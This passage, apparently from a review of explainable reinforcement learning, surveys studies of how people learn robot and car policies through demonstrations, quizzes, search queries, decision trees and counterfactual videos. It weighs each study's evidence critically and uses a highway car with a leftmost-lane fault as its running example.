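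*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) follows this with a demonstration in which avoiding the mud would take four extra steps, and this time the robot goes straight through. If it crosses one patch, the penalty for mud is at most four steps. Together, the two demonstrations place the penalty between two and four steps.

In general, a demonstration rules out any weights, w, under which an alternative route would have scored higher:

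w · (μ_robot − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

Here μ counts how often each feature occurs along a route, with later occurrences discounted. In the first demonstration, the robot's route has one fewer patch of mud and two more steps than the alternative. With a weight of −1 for each step, the condition becomes −w_mud − 2 ≥ 0, so w_mud can be at most −2.

The weights that satisfy every such condition form the demonstration's behaviour equivalence class, the set of reward functions that would make the robot's route optimal. Doubling all the weights wouldn't change the robot's behaviour, so researchers fix the weights' overall size. With three features, the possible weights form the surface of a sphere, and each condition rules out half of it. An ideal learner learns more from a demonstration that leaves a smaller area.

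In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) use these classes to look for the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a task. Their program, SCOT, converts every possible demonstration into conditions on the weights and removes redundant conditions. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most remaining conditions until none are left.

The method assumes that the agent always acts optimally for its reward, which seriously limits its use for finding faults. A clip of the highway car braking for a truck in the second lane implies that braking is at least as good as accelerating. A clip of it accelerating in the leftmost lane implies the reverse. If the lane isn't one of the features, both clips can be optimal only if braking and accelerating are equally good, and a viewer who concluded this would be wrong about all four lanes.

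### Why people need more than the minimum

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) applied machine teaching to a simulated car on a three-lane highway with one other vehicle. The car weighed its distance from the other vehicle against features such as acceleration, turning and progress towards its goal. One example was enough to teach an ideal learner, because of all the weights tested, only the correct ones would have produced exactly that route.

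The researchers expected people to be less exact. In their most successful alternative model, the viewer rejects a set of weights only if it would have produced a visibly different route. People then watched the chosen examples and picked the car's route from four options in each of six new situations. The score combined accuracy and confidence. People who saw the examples chosen for the inexact viewer scored higher than those who saw the single example (p = 0.025), but not significantly higher than those who saw eight random examples (p = 0.23).

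The cause seemed to be that the examples left out some of the car's responses. In each kind of traffic, the car had two possible responses, such as merging in front of another vehicle or behind it. People who saw only one tended to assume that the car always did that, and they did worse than people who saw neither. When Huang and colleagues added examples to cover all the responses, the method beat random examples (p = 0.049), although this result would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. Random examples that covered every response were not significantly better than ordinary random ones (p = 0.159).

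Showing a driver only good behaviour could mislead them. After watching clips of the car braking in three lanes, a driver could have a worse idea of what it will do in the fourth than if they had seen no clips at all.

In Lee and colleagues' 2021 experiments, demonstrations that were more informative in theory didn't teach people more. They gave 54 people two or three demonstrations for each of three tasks and asked them to predict the agent's route in new scenes. People predicted the best route 61% of the time after the most informative demonstrations, 65% after moderately informative ones and 67% after the least informative ones. The differences were not significant, but people also rated the demonstrations that were most informative in theory as the least informative.

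The researchers suspected that people needed scaffolding, which means starting with easy material and gradually adding difficulty. They showed another 108 people five demonstrations for each task, ordered from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or all hard. Overall accuracy was much the same in all three groups, but on the hardest scenes, people who saw only hard demonstrations were right 46% of the time, compared with 34% for the easy-to-hard group. The hard demonstrations looked most like the hard tests, which suggests that some participants were imitating what they had seen.

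How the demonstrations looked also mattered. Some participants saw uncluttered scenes that changed little from one to the next except in the feature that altered the robot's route. They were right in 45% of the hardest scenes, compared with 31% for those who saw cluttered scenes with little in common.

The equivalence classes were more useful for judging how hard a scene would be to predict. If many weights lead to the same route, a person with only a rough idea of the reward can still predict that route. Across both experiments, people were right in 89% of the scenes the method classed as easy, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones. An examiner could use these difficulty ratings to avoid passing a driver who has answered only easy questions.

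### Surprising the viewer

SCOT compares the robot's route with alternatives in which the robot takes one different action and then follows its normal policy. Lee and colleagues point out that people don't think of such alternatives. Someone who has just seen the robot avoid mud will expect it to go all the way around the next patch, but SCOT might use a route that sidesteps some of the mud and then goes through the rest.

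In their 2022 study, they therefore sampled weights that a person might currently believe in and worked out which route that person would expect from each. The program showed the demonstration that would rule out the most beliefs, updated its estimate of what the person believed, and repeated. They also tried introducing the features gradually, for example teaching the penalty for mud before the reward for recharging the battery.

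The analysis covered 212 people. Surprising demonstrations raised accuracy on hard scenes from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%, with no significant difference overall. These demonstrations also took more mental effort (p = 0.03). Introducing the features gradually had no significant effect overall, but it seems to have prevented the losses on easy scenes. Among people who saw surprising demonstrations, accuracy on easy scenes was 91% with the gradual introduction and 75% without it.

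A supervisor might accept a few more errors in easy scenes in return for fewer in hard ones, but only if the hard scenes are also the dangerous ones. The method measures how precisely someone has to know the reward, and a scene can require precise knowledge even when a mistake would do very little harm.

### Testing and correcting the viewer

A program that chooses all its demonstrations in advance won't detect when the viewer misunderstands one. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) add tests so that the program can correct its estimate of what the viewer believes.

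The program represents the person's possible beliefs as a large set of points, each standing for one set of reward weights. After a demonstration, it favours the points that are consistent with it and reduces the influence of the others according to how badly they conflict. It doesn't remove those points at once, so if the person then gives a wrong answer, it can return to beliefs it had considered unlikely.

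Each lesson covers one part of the reward, such as the limits on the penalty for mud. After the demonstrations, the person draws the route they expect the robot to take in a scene that looks quite different. If they get it wrong, the program shows the correct route next to theirs, gives a simpler demonstration of the point they missed and tests them again. If they fail again, it keeps testing them and giving feedback until they get one right.

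Lee and colleagues compared three versions in a study with 204 people, 68 in each group. They measured regret, the difference in reward between the best route and the one the person predicted.

| Teaching method | Average regret (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and feedback | 0.29 |
| Demonstrations, tests, feedback and extra teaching after errors | 0.24 |

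Regret was 43% lower with the full method than with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). The middle version did not differ significantly from either. Most of the benefit came from the harder of the two tasks, in which the agent had to decide whether a skateboard was worth a detour. Regret on that task fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

The groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, so the full method's advantage didn't come simply from giving everyone more material. But the method could give extra help to people who were struggling, and that additional practice may explain some of the improvement.

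People didn't notice the benefit, and their ratings of how well they understood the agent did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.41). In the skateboard task, people who had tests and feedback but no extra teaching found the method less usable than people who only watched demonstrations. Several wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. A company that chose its training method by user ratings might therefore choose the one that taught people least.

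### Estimating what each person believes

People start with different expectations, so one set of examples may not suit everyone. Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, show that as the learners in a group become more different, a single demonstration may not be able to teach them all. A program can test each person first and choose examples to suit them. Yeung, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*, did this with an image classifier by testing which kinds of case each person predicted worst and explaining those next.

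Personalized Policy Summarization (PPS), a program by Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, does this for policies. It keeps an estimate of how strongly the user believes in each candidate policy and asks the user what the robot would do in particular states, choosing those where the answer will reveal most about which candidate the user has in mind. For the highway car, a question about a truck in the second lane would reveal little, because drivers would answer "brake" whether or not they knew about the bad lane.

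After each quiz, the program finds the candidate that best fits the answers and shifts its estimate towards that candidate. It also sets the probability of comprehension, which starts at 0.5, to the share of questions the user has answered correctly so far. Then it picks the examples that should most increase the user's belief in the real policy. In tests with simulated users, the estimate of what the user believed was acceptable after about three quizzes.

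The estimates were much less accurate for real people. Qian and colleagues recruited 33 participants online and described a robot's goals to them, so that the researchers would know what the participants believed. In a rescue task, for example, the robot would put out a fire, clear rubbish, fetch medicine and then deliver a first-aid kit. The researchers then tested whether PPS could identify the described policy from the participants' answers to three quizzes of four questions each.

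| | Rescue | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate policies | 24 | 32 |
| Correct policy identified | 12 of 33 people | 2 of 33 people |
| Very similar policy identified | 7 people | 12 people |
| Average answers that matched the description | 9.09 of 12 | 5.97 of 12 |

Random guessing would identify the correct policy for about one person in each task, so the navigation result is hardly better than chance. But many participants gave answers that didn't fit the description they had read. They may have misunderstood it or stopped paying attention, in which case PPS could have estimated their real beliefs correctly and still been marked wrong. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

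Near misses could also matter, because the few states where two policies differ could all involve the same situation, such as driving in the leftmost lane of a highway. In the navigation task, the similar policy chose the same action as the correct one in 96.47% of the 400 states, so the two differed in about 14.

The researchers then tested the whole method in person on 30 people at Rice University, with 15 in each group. Everyone first learned one policy from the same six examples and then had to learn a changed version. For the new policy, both groups saw three examples, answered two short quizzes and saw three more. PPS used the quiz answers to personalise the examples for only one group.

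At the end, participants ranked the robot's goals by priority and removed false ones. Average scores were higher with personalised examples in both tasks (86.15% against 70.77% for navigation, and 88.46% against 76.92% for rescue). Qian and colleagues describe the improvement as significant but give no p-values, and the groups were small. The personalised group also scored higher on questions about individual actions, but the improvement was clearest for goals, and knowing a car's goals does little to help a driver recognise where it fails.

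Participants didn't mind the quizzes, even though nobody told them the correct answers. When asked how they would divide their time, 16 of the 30 chose to spend a quarter on questions and the rest on examples, and eight chose an even split.

### Explaining and correcting wrong predictions

The demonstrations in these studies show only what the agent really does. Mathematics teachers sometimes also show pupils a wrong solution and ask them to find the mistake, which can help them remember the material for longer. Narayan's (2025) Carnegie Mellon University thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tests whether this works for robot policies. A similar exercise for the highway car would show it braking for a truck in the leftmost lane and ask the driver what is wrong with the clip.

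The thesis uses the version of Lee and colleagues' method that has tests and feedback but no extra teaching. Narayan divided 39 people into three groups. The 14 in the control group predicted the robot's route in each test. Another 13 also explained their reasoning, an exercise called self-explanation. The remaining 12 saw an incorrect route, explained the error, and then gave and explained the correct route. Narayan based the incorrect routes on the most common wrong answers in Lee and colleagues' data.

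Everyone took a test straight after the lessons, and 30 people took a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The results did not support any of the thesis's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or regret on either test, or in how demanding they found the learning. The average number of correct answers rose between the tests in the two groups that gave explanations and fell in the control group, but these differences were not significant (p = 0.59 for correct answers and p = 0.23 for regret).

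Narayan takes the trend as a sign that explaining and correcting errors helps people remember a policy, but the evidence is very weak. Only eight of the 13 people in the self-explanation group returned for the second test, compared with 12 of 14 in the control group, and those who came back may have been keener to learn. Some participants also wrote very short or nonsensical explanations, so they may not have done much of the exercise. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

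The explanations provide some evidence about how people reason. Two coders sorted 363 of them by type and agreed on 78% of those that both had read. Of the 25 people who gave explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and costs, and two mostly copied earlier demonstrations. Those who reasoned about rewards generally did best on both tests.

Narayan concludes that inverse reinforcement learning is a reasonable model of how people learn a policy. That may be true of small grid tasks like these, but most people in Lage and colleagues' HIV task relied on imitation instead. Lee and colleagues also warned in 2021 that their tutorials may have encouraged people to think about rewards by telling them which features affected the score, which a driver who has only watched clips of a car isn't told.

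## Letting users question and inspect the policy

Programs that choose examples for a driver can be wrong about what the driver already believes. Drivers can avoid this by asking the program about situations that puzzle them, such as a slow truck ahead.

### When, why and why not

Hayes and Shah published a method in 2017 that lets a user ask when a robot performs some action. A program returns a short description of the states in which the robot does so. The program describes each state by yes-or-no features and looks for a compact logical expression that separates the states where the robot takes the action from those where it doesn't.

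Suppose that two features describe the highway car's situation:

| Leftmost lane? | Vehicle close ahead? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Accelerate |
| No | Yes | Brake |
| Yes | No | Accelerate |
| Yes | Yes | Accelerate |

The program uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure that merges rows that have the same action and differ in only one feature. The last two rows merge into "leftmost lane", because a vehicle ahead makes no difference there. The first and third merge into "no vehicle close ahead". So the answer to "When do you accelerate?" is "in the leftmost lane, or when no vehicle is close ahead". A driver who asked this routine question would learn that the agent accelerates in the leftmost lane even when a vehicle is close ahead, without having suspected it beforehand.

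This works only if the designers included the lane as a feature. Without it, the program could not distinguish the second row from the fourth, although the car brakes in one and accelerates in the other. The answer could also omit a rare fault, since Amitai and colleagues describe the expression as covering most of the relevant states.

With many features, the sentences become long. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, replace them with diagrams in a program called PolicyExplainer. It first trains a decision tree to imitate the policy. The tree is a series of tests on the features, such as "is the gap under 40 metres?", and each path through it ends in an action. The program uses the tree to answer three kinds of question:

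- **Why did the agent do this?** The diagram shows the tests on the path that leads from the present state to the action.
- **Why not do something else?** The program finds the most similar state in which the agent takes the action the user expected, and shows both paths.
- **When does the agent do this?** The program shows the three paths that cover the most states in which the agent takes the action.

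A driver might ask why the car accelerated towards a truck in the leftmost lane instead of braking. The most similar state in which it brakes would probably have the same gap, but one lane to the right, so the two paths would differ in the lane and show the driver the fault. A driver who asked when the car accelerates could miss the fault, because the three most common paths might all describe open road.

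Mishra and colleagues report that their trees matched the policies at least 99% of the time. If scenes with a truck in the leftmost lane make up less than 1% of states, a tree could be wrong about all of them and still reach that figure. In an HIV treatment task, the program also used only 568 states, selected with an importance score from HIGHLIGHTS, so its answers would leave out any danger found only in states that scored low.

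Ten computer science students compared the diagrams with written answers from a version of Hayes and Shah's method. All ten preferred the diagrams, and several gave up on some of the written answers because they were too long to follow. Three HIV researchers who tried PolicyExplainer found it easy to use. But the students only rated the explanations and never had to predict what the agent would do, so the study doesn't show that the diagrams taught them more than the written answers did.

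### Searching recordings for a scene

ASQ-IT, a tool built by Amitai and colleagues, uses video to answer questions about an agent. Before anyone asks a question, a program runs the agent in a simulator and records what it does, without needing access to the agent's network or rewards. Small functions written by an expert then label every frame with the statements that are true of it, such as "lane 1" or "behind another vehicle". The function for a lane, for example, checks whether the car's position across the road falls within that lane.

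The user describes a scene using drop-down menus. They can set the car's lane and its position relative to other vehicles at the start and end of the clip, and add a constraint on what happens in between. The highway version allows 30,000 queries.

ASQ-IT translates the user's choices into linear temporal logic over finite traces, a notation for describing how a sequence with a definite end unfolds. Its main operators are:

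- **X p**: p is true in the next frame.
- **F p**: p is true now or in some later frame.
- **G p**: p is true from now until the end.
- **p U q**: p stays true until q is true.

Suppose that lane 1 is the leftmost lane and a driver wants to see how the car gets out from behind a truck in lane 2. The driver chooses "lane 2" and "behind" for the start, "lane 3" for the end, and the constraint that "behind" changes. The program writes this as

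(lane-2 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane-3

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The clip must start with the car in lane 2 behind a vehicle, include a moment when it is no longer behind one, and end in lane 3.

The program then turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a recording frame by frame and keeps track of how much of the pattern it has found. A very short recording might look like this:

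| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Behind a vehicle? | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Reading forwards, the automaton completes the pattern at frame 4, which becomes the end of the clip. A reversed automaton then reads backwards from frame 4 until it reaches a frame where the pattern could have started. This is frame 3, so the match is frames 3 and 4. The search then continues from frame 5. The designers also set a minimum and maximum length for clips. In their tests, the search took an average of 0.2 seconds, building the automaton 1.2 seconds and producing the video 0.4 seconds.

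The driver tries the same query for the leftmost lane, starting in lane 1 and ending in lane 2. In lane 1 the car only accelerates, so the search returns no clips. This could mean that the car never gets out from behind a vehicle there, or that it was never behind one in any of the recordings. To find out, the driver can remove the end lane and the constraint, and search for any clip that starts in lane 1 behind a vehicle. If the library has one, the driver will see the car accelerate. If not, ASQ-IT can't answer the question, because it can only show behaviour that the simulator has recorded.

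Specifying how a clip ends can also hide failures. One participant in Amitai and colleagues' research set an end lane to test whether the car would reach it or crash on the way. The interviewer had to explain that the tool shows only clips that match the whole query, so failed attempts would not appear. The driver's query about lane 2 would leave out any recording where the car hit the truck before reaching lane 3.

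Even with a query that has no end condition, a user can miss a fault that occurs only sometimes. ASQ-IT first shows up to four randomly chosen matching clips, and the user can load more. If the car misbehaves in one matching clip out of ten, the first four will all look fine about 66% of the time.

### How people used the search tool

Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people without training in logic could understand the queries. They recruited 40 people online and analysed the answers of 38. After about ten minutes of training, participants matched queries to videos and to written descriptions. They answered six questions, each with four options, and did significantly better than chance on all of them (p < 0.03). On four of the six, about 90% of answers were correct.

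About 90% of the wrong answers came from people ignoring or misunderstanding the constraints, or confusing being behind another car with being in front of it. The second mistake could be dangerous because a driver who made it would watch the car drive safely ahead of a truck and conclude that it drives safely behind one.

The second study tested whether the tool helps people diagnose a fault. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning examined cars that drove normally until a particular event triggered a different policy. Eight used ASQ-IT. The other five had 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids similar scenes, and could rewatch them.

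In a warm-up task, participants picked the trigger from a list of four. All eight ASQ-IT users found it, most of them quickly. In the main task, the car began trying to hit other vehicles whenever it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. Participants saw two clips of this, suggested possible triggers and used their tool to check them. They scored three points for the exact trigger, one for a partly correct answer and none for an unrelated one.

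| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested the exact trigger after two clips | 2 | 4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average final score (out of 3) | 1.88 | 1.40 |
| Average number of clip viewings while checking, including repeats | 30 | 47 |

Three of the five people in the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group had the right answer and then abandoned it for a vaguer one. They complained that they couldn't find the clips they needed to test their ideas. One ASQ-IT user first thought, wrongly, that the car was trying to catch up with faster traffic, but identified the exact trigger after nine queries and 72 clips.

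With so few people, the difference in final scores could easily be due to chance, but the accounts of how participants worked make it plausible that searching helps people test a suspicion. The study didn't test whether searching helps them form one, because participants already knew that the car was faulty and what it did wrong, and had seen the fault twice.

### Users choosing their own examples

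Qian and Unhelkar compared examples chosen by a program with examples chosen by the user. Their 24 participants learned about three simulated robots, which carried out rescues, moved around a room and sorted recycling. Participants used a different method for each robot and saw 25 examples of its behaviour each time:

- **Teacher-chosen:** an algorithm by Huang and colleagues picked all the examples.
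- **User-chosen:** participants set up situations themselves, for instance by moving the robot or removing a fire, and asked what it would do.
- **Mixed:** participants divided the 25 examples between their own questions and sequences of five picked by AI Teacher, Qian and Unhelkar's program, which uses a Bayesian model of the user.

Participants then predicted the robot's action in 20 situations and ranked its goals. Across all robots and methods, they predicted 75% of actions correctly and averaged 3.56 out of 5 on the goal ranking. For the recycling robot, people who used the mixed method scored 90%, and those who saw only teacher-chosen examples scored 68%. The mixed method also had higher average scores than the teacher-chosen one for the other two robots, and about the same as the user-chosen one.

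However, the method had a statistically significant effect only on how people rated the experience (p = 0.049), not on how well they predicted actions (p = 0.17) or understood goals (p = 0.22). Qian and Unhelkar acknowledge these results and suggest that the sample may have been too small, yet they write in a heading that the mixed method "outperforms" the teacher-chosen one. They conclude that "interactivity improves user understanding of robot policies and objectives", which is stronger than their tests justify. They also say that interactive teaching can reduce the time people need, but the experiment fixed the number of examples and compared scores.

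The 22-point gap for the recycling robot is large enough to deserve a follow-up, although only eight people used each method with that robot. Even if the gap is real, better example selection, rather than interactivity, could explain some of it, because the mixed method's ready-made examples came from AI Teacher and the teacher-chosen examples from a different algorithm.

In the final survey, 92% of participants rated asking their own questions as important to their learning, and three-quarters wanted both kinds of example and control over the balance between them. One participant thought that people who didn't ask their own questions could go through the teacher's examples without paying attention.

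### Reading the policy as a tree or a text

A driver could read the whole policy instead of asking questions about it, if it were in a readable form. One way is to train a decision tree to copy a neural network, as PolicyExplainer does, but the tree may differ from the network. Another is to train the agent as a decision tree from the start, so that the tree the driver reads is the policy that drives the car.

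*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) uses a tree of this kind, three levels deep, as the policy for a car on a three-lane highway. The researchers took the tree from a collection that people had specified by hand. They showed each of 231 participants, recruited online, the policy in one of four formats: the tree itself, a paragraph of text, a simplified text with clearer layout, or a short program made of if-else statements.

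Participants first watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next in each, choosing from five options. They then received the explanation and made the predictions again. They also rated their confidence each time, on a scale that the researchers converted to values from 0.2 to 1. The score measured how much the explanation had helped:

score = Σ c_after δ_after − Σ c_before δ_before

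The sums run over the four questions, c is the confidence, and δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Someone who was wrong with a confidence of 0.8 before the explanation and right with the same confidence afterwards would gain 1.6 points on that question. Someone who became more confident in a wrong answer would lose points, which makes the score useful for safety.

The tree led to better scores than the simplified text (p < 0.001), and so did the program (p < 0.05). People with the tree also answered more questions correctly than those with either text, by an estimated one or slightly more out of four. Yet participants rated the simplified text more useful than the tree (p < 0.05) or the program (p < 0.001).

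Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience, and the tree's advantage over the simplified text was significantly smaller among people with little experience (p < 0.001). Some people without programming experience found the program confusing, and one said it made them "second guess" their first choice. The tree may therefore help ordinary drivers much less than the overall result suggests.

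The study also varied people's first impression of the car. Before making their predictions, they watched a video of it either reaching a finish line or crashing, with the same policy in both videos. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the car but were no worse at using the explanation.

All four formats described the policy completely and correctly, but this was possible only because the policy was so small. A tree that accurately described a neural network trained on thousands of road scenes might have too many branches to read. Trimming it would mean leaving out some situations, and a rule for a single combination of lane and traffic could be among the first removed.

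### Reviewing a run step by step

People who inspect an agent in their own way may look at very different things and reach different verdicts. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapt a procedure that the US Army introduced in the 1970s to evaluate its training exercises. A facilitator first explains the rules of the review and the agent's objectives. The reviewer then works through a recorded run in short stretches, repeating the same four steps:

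1. Say what should happen next.
2. Watch the next few decisions and describe what happened.
3. Say why it happened, note anything good, bad or interesting on a card, and then look at the agent's explanation.
4. Decide whether to let the agent make such decisions on one's behalf, and say what it should do differently.

At the end, the reviewer sums up what went well and what went badly.

It matters that the driver predicts before watching. If the driver says the highway car should brake as it approaches a truck in the leftmost lane, and the car then accelerates, this contradicts a definite expectation. Someone who watched the same clip without predicting might explain the acceleration away. The driver also doesn't have to suspect a problem in that lane beforehand, as long as the recording includes it.

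Dodge and colleagues tried the procedure with 11 students who knew strategy games but had never taken an AI course. The students reviewed an agent playing a custom game in StarCraft II. The explanation was a diagram of the futures the agent had considered, showing its possible actions, the opponent's likely replies and the predicted results. The main part of each session took about 50 minutes and stopped at eight of the game's 22 decision points.

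Many participants said the procedure organised their thinking, and only one said it hadn't helped. The questions also led them to consider things such as what could happen, what the agent did and how to improve it. In a second study, participants used the diagrams to show that some of the agent's predictions were wrong.

The first study had no comparison group, so it can't show that people find more faults through a structured review than through an hour of unguided watching. A review of 61 studies found that the original procedure moderately helped people, but they were reviewing human performance, which they already understood far better than an agent's.

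### Questions about a team of agents

Questions are harder to answer when several agents work together and each sees only its own surroundings. A rescue coordinator might ask when robots 2 and 4 clear a blocked road. If the robots share no clock, their records may not show whether another robot put out a nearby fire before or after they cleared the road.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, published in November 2025, describes a program that includes this uncertainty in its answers. The program combines each robot's list of completed tasks into a diagram, with arrows between tasks whose order is known. If robot 2 clears debris before it joins robot 4 on the road, an arrow leads from the debris to the road. If nothing connects the fire to the road, the order of those two tasks is unknown. The program compares diagrams from many simulated runs and simplifies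 the conditions with the same algorithm Hayes and Shah used. Its answer in this example is that the robots must clear the debris first and *may* need to put out the fire.

The coordinator can also ask why the robots don't do a task under certain conditions, or what they do after finishing one. To answer a "why not" question, the program compares the coordinator's conditions with those in runs where the robots completed the task, and reports what is missing.

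"Must" is too strong for some of these answers. If the robots happened to clear the debris first in every simulated run, the program could report that step as a requirement even though the robots could have cleared the road without it. A coordinator who believed the answer might then send people to remove debris that wasn't in the way.

The answers are much shorter than those from a method that explains each robot separately and merges the results. In a rescue simulation with nine robots and seven tasks, an answer to a "when" question contained nine definite conditions and two possible ones, compared with 54 conditions in the merged version. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, however, the new method's answer contained 153 possible conditions and no definite ones, so it would be of little help.

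In a study with 21 people, the new answers led to significantly more correct predictions than the merged ones for all three kinds of question (p ≤ 0.01). Participants also rated the new answers higher. But the researchers chose the questions, so the study doesn't show whether participants would have thought to ask them.

### Asking in plain language

Amitai and colleagues first let people type requests in their own words. In pilot studies with the game Frogger, people wrote requests such as "The Frog can hop away from vehicles", which were too ambiguous for the search program. The researchers then tried templates and eventually settled on menus.

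Language models can now interpret such requests. TalkToAgent (2025), for example, uses them to answer typed questions about a trained agent. Amitai and colleagues see a language model as a natural addition to ASQ-IT, but warn that it could make the tool less effective by removing the limits that menus place on a query.

If a driver types "Is the car safe behind trucks?", the language model still has to determine which lanes to include, how close the truck should be and what counts as safe. If it searches all four lanes together, most of the clips could come from the three where the car brakes. The driver would then get a reassuring answer about the lanes as a group and might never learn that the car behaves differently in the fourth.

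Showing the completed menus before the search would let the driver check the interpretation and notice that the lane was set to "any". The first ASQ-IT study suggests that most people could read such a query after some training, though they might still mix up "behind" and "in front of".

### Faults that nobody thinks to ask about

Qian and Unhelkar point out that asking questions works well only if users know what they don't know. Their results give some evidence that people choose questions well, since participants who picked all their examples did about as well as those who used the mixed method. But the robots in that experiment had no hidden fault for people to find. Participants also had the most trouble with the robot that moved around the room, although it had the fewest states. The researchers suspect this was because it did things people didn't expect, such as driving backwards.

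When Amitai and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see the highway car do, the respondents mostly mentioned critical situations such as obstacles, merging lanes and emergency vehicles. These requests are sensible and reflect what is dangerous for human drivers. A human who can brake in one lane can brake in any lane, so experience gives a driver no reason to check each lane separately.

Users can avoid this problem by working through the possibilities systematically. ASQ-IT's menus offer 25 combinations of starting lane and position. Watching four clips for each would mean at most 100 clips, or about 17 minutes at ten seconds each. The driver would reach "lane 1, behind a vehicle" because it was on the list.

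Such a list covers only the features that the designers put in the menus. Participants wanted to specify the car's speed and its distance from other vehicles, which the highway version didn't allow. If the car failed only at high speed, the failures would be scattered among ordinary clips, and a random sample of four could easily include none of them. Adding three speed ranges to the menus would triple the number of combinations to 75, and each further feature would multiply it again.

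Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with a HIGHLIGHTS summary and then using queries to investigate anything odd. This would help if the summary showed a sign of the fault, such as one clip of the car speeding up behind another vehicle. If the fault appeared only in states with low importance scores, the driver would still need the systematic search. If the car was never behind a truck in the leftmost lane while the simulator was recording, the search would find no examples, but the driver would at least know which scene to test next.

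## Showing behaviour in unfamiliar situations and after an update

If no recording shows the highway car behind a truck in the leftmost lane, someone has to put the car in that situation to find out what it does. Recordings of even a well-trained agent can have gaps like this. A car that earns points for keeping right may rarely enter the leftmost lane, so it gets little practice there and there are few clips to study.

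### How normal operation hides failures

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides states into three groups. On-policy states are those an agent meets when it follows its own policy. Off-policy states are those it could reach by acting differently. Unreachable states are valid under the environment's rules, but no series of actions leads to them from the agent's usual starting point.

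The researchers trained agents on Amidar, where the player scores by travelling along each line segment of the maze for the first time. Every game began from the same position. When the researchers filled in one segment before the start, an agent's reward fell to roughly a tenth of normal, although the change left it slightly closer to finishing the level. After some such changes, the agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before the agent had completed a segment. The agent also overestimated how much reward it would collect from off-policy and unreachable states, so its value estimates did not indicate that it would do badly. An agent that began each training game with 50 random actions collected almost twice as much reward in the altered games.

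### Handing over control and taking it back

Frost and colleagues look for unfamiliar states by temporarily giving control to a second policy, whose only job is to explore:

1. Run the agent in its training environment and pause at a random moment.
2. Let the exploring policy act for a fixed number of steps.
3. Give control back to the agent for the rest of the run.
4. Show the user what the agent does from that point on.

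The researchers call the states where the agent regains control "counterfactual" because the videos show what it would do if it found itself there. For the highway car, the exploring policy might steer into the leftmost lane behind a truck and then return control to the agent. A programmer could place the car there directly, but might also create scenes that could never happen. The exploring policy can reach only states that some series of actions leads to.

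Ideally, the explorer would visit the states that the agent will encounter in use. Since nobody knows these in advance, the researchers aim for an even spread over all reachable states, and suggest favouring likely states if the user knows which are likely. With an even spread over four lanes, ten random clips would miss the leftmost lane only about 6% of the time, but the clips from that lane might not include a truck.

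Frost and colleagues distinguish five kinds of distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations in training and in use. The highway examples here are invented:

| What changes | Highway example | Can the method help? |
|---|---|---|
| A. The agent starts somewhere it could have reached in training | It joins the road in the leftmost lane | Yes |
| B. It starts somewhere it could not have reached | The road has a fifth lane | Probably not |
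| C. The surroundings change, but the agent represents them in much the same way | A crash barrier is missing | Yes, if the agent acts as before |
| D. Actions have different effects everywhere | The whole road is icy | Probably not |
| E. Actions have different effects in a few places | One bridge is icy | It can't predict the skid, but can show what the agent does afterwards |

It may be hard to tell whether a change belongs in group C. The filled-in segment in Amidar also looked like a minor change, but the agent's behaviour collapsed.

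### What people learned from the counterfactual videos

The researchers tested only the first kind of shift, in a simple grid of connected rooms. Participants watched ten videos of an agent, either random, chosen to show critical states, or counterfactual. In one task, they saw the agent in a room where it usually failed and picked its real behaviour from three videos. In the other, they predicted whether the agent would succeed from various starting points.

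| Videos shown | Chose the real behaviour (chance: 33%) | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual | 36% | 69% |

In the first task, which had ten people per group, those who saw counterfactual videos did significantly better than the other two groups, but still little better than chance. The other two groups did far worse than chance. They had never seen the agent in the test room, and one of the wrong answers showed a policy that always succeeded there. They probably picked it because the agent had done well in every video, so the counterfactual videos helped mainly by not misleading people.

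In the second task, participants judged two agents, each of which could succeed from only one of the four rooms. The differences between groups were not significant. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, someone who always answered "fail" would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any group was. Frost and colleagues noticed that some people assumed an agent that did well in one situation would do well everywhere.

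The exploring policy was also unusually good because the researchers wrote it by hand to pick any reachable square and go there, which is feasible in a few small rooms. On a highway, the explorer would probably need training too, and might miss the same places as the agent. Watkins, Huang and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Explaining robot policies*, a journal article by some of the same researchers, that exploratory states are more effective when conditions change, but the two grid tasks support a weaker claim.

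### Searching for situations that produce a behaviour

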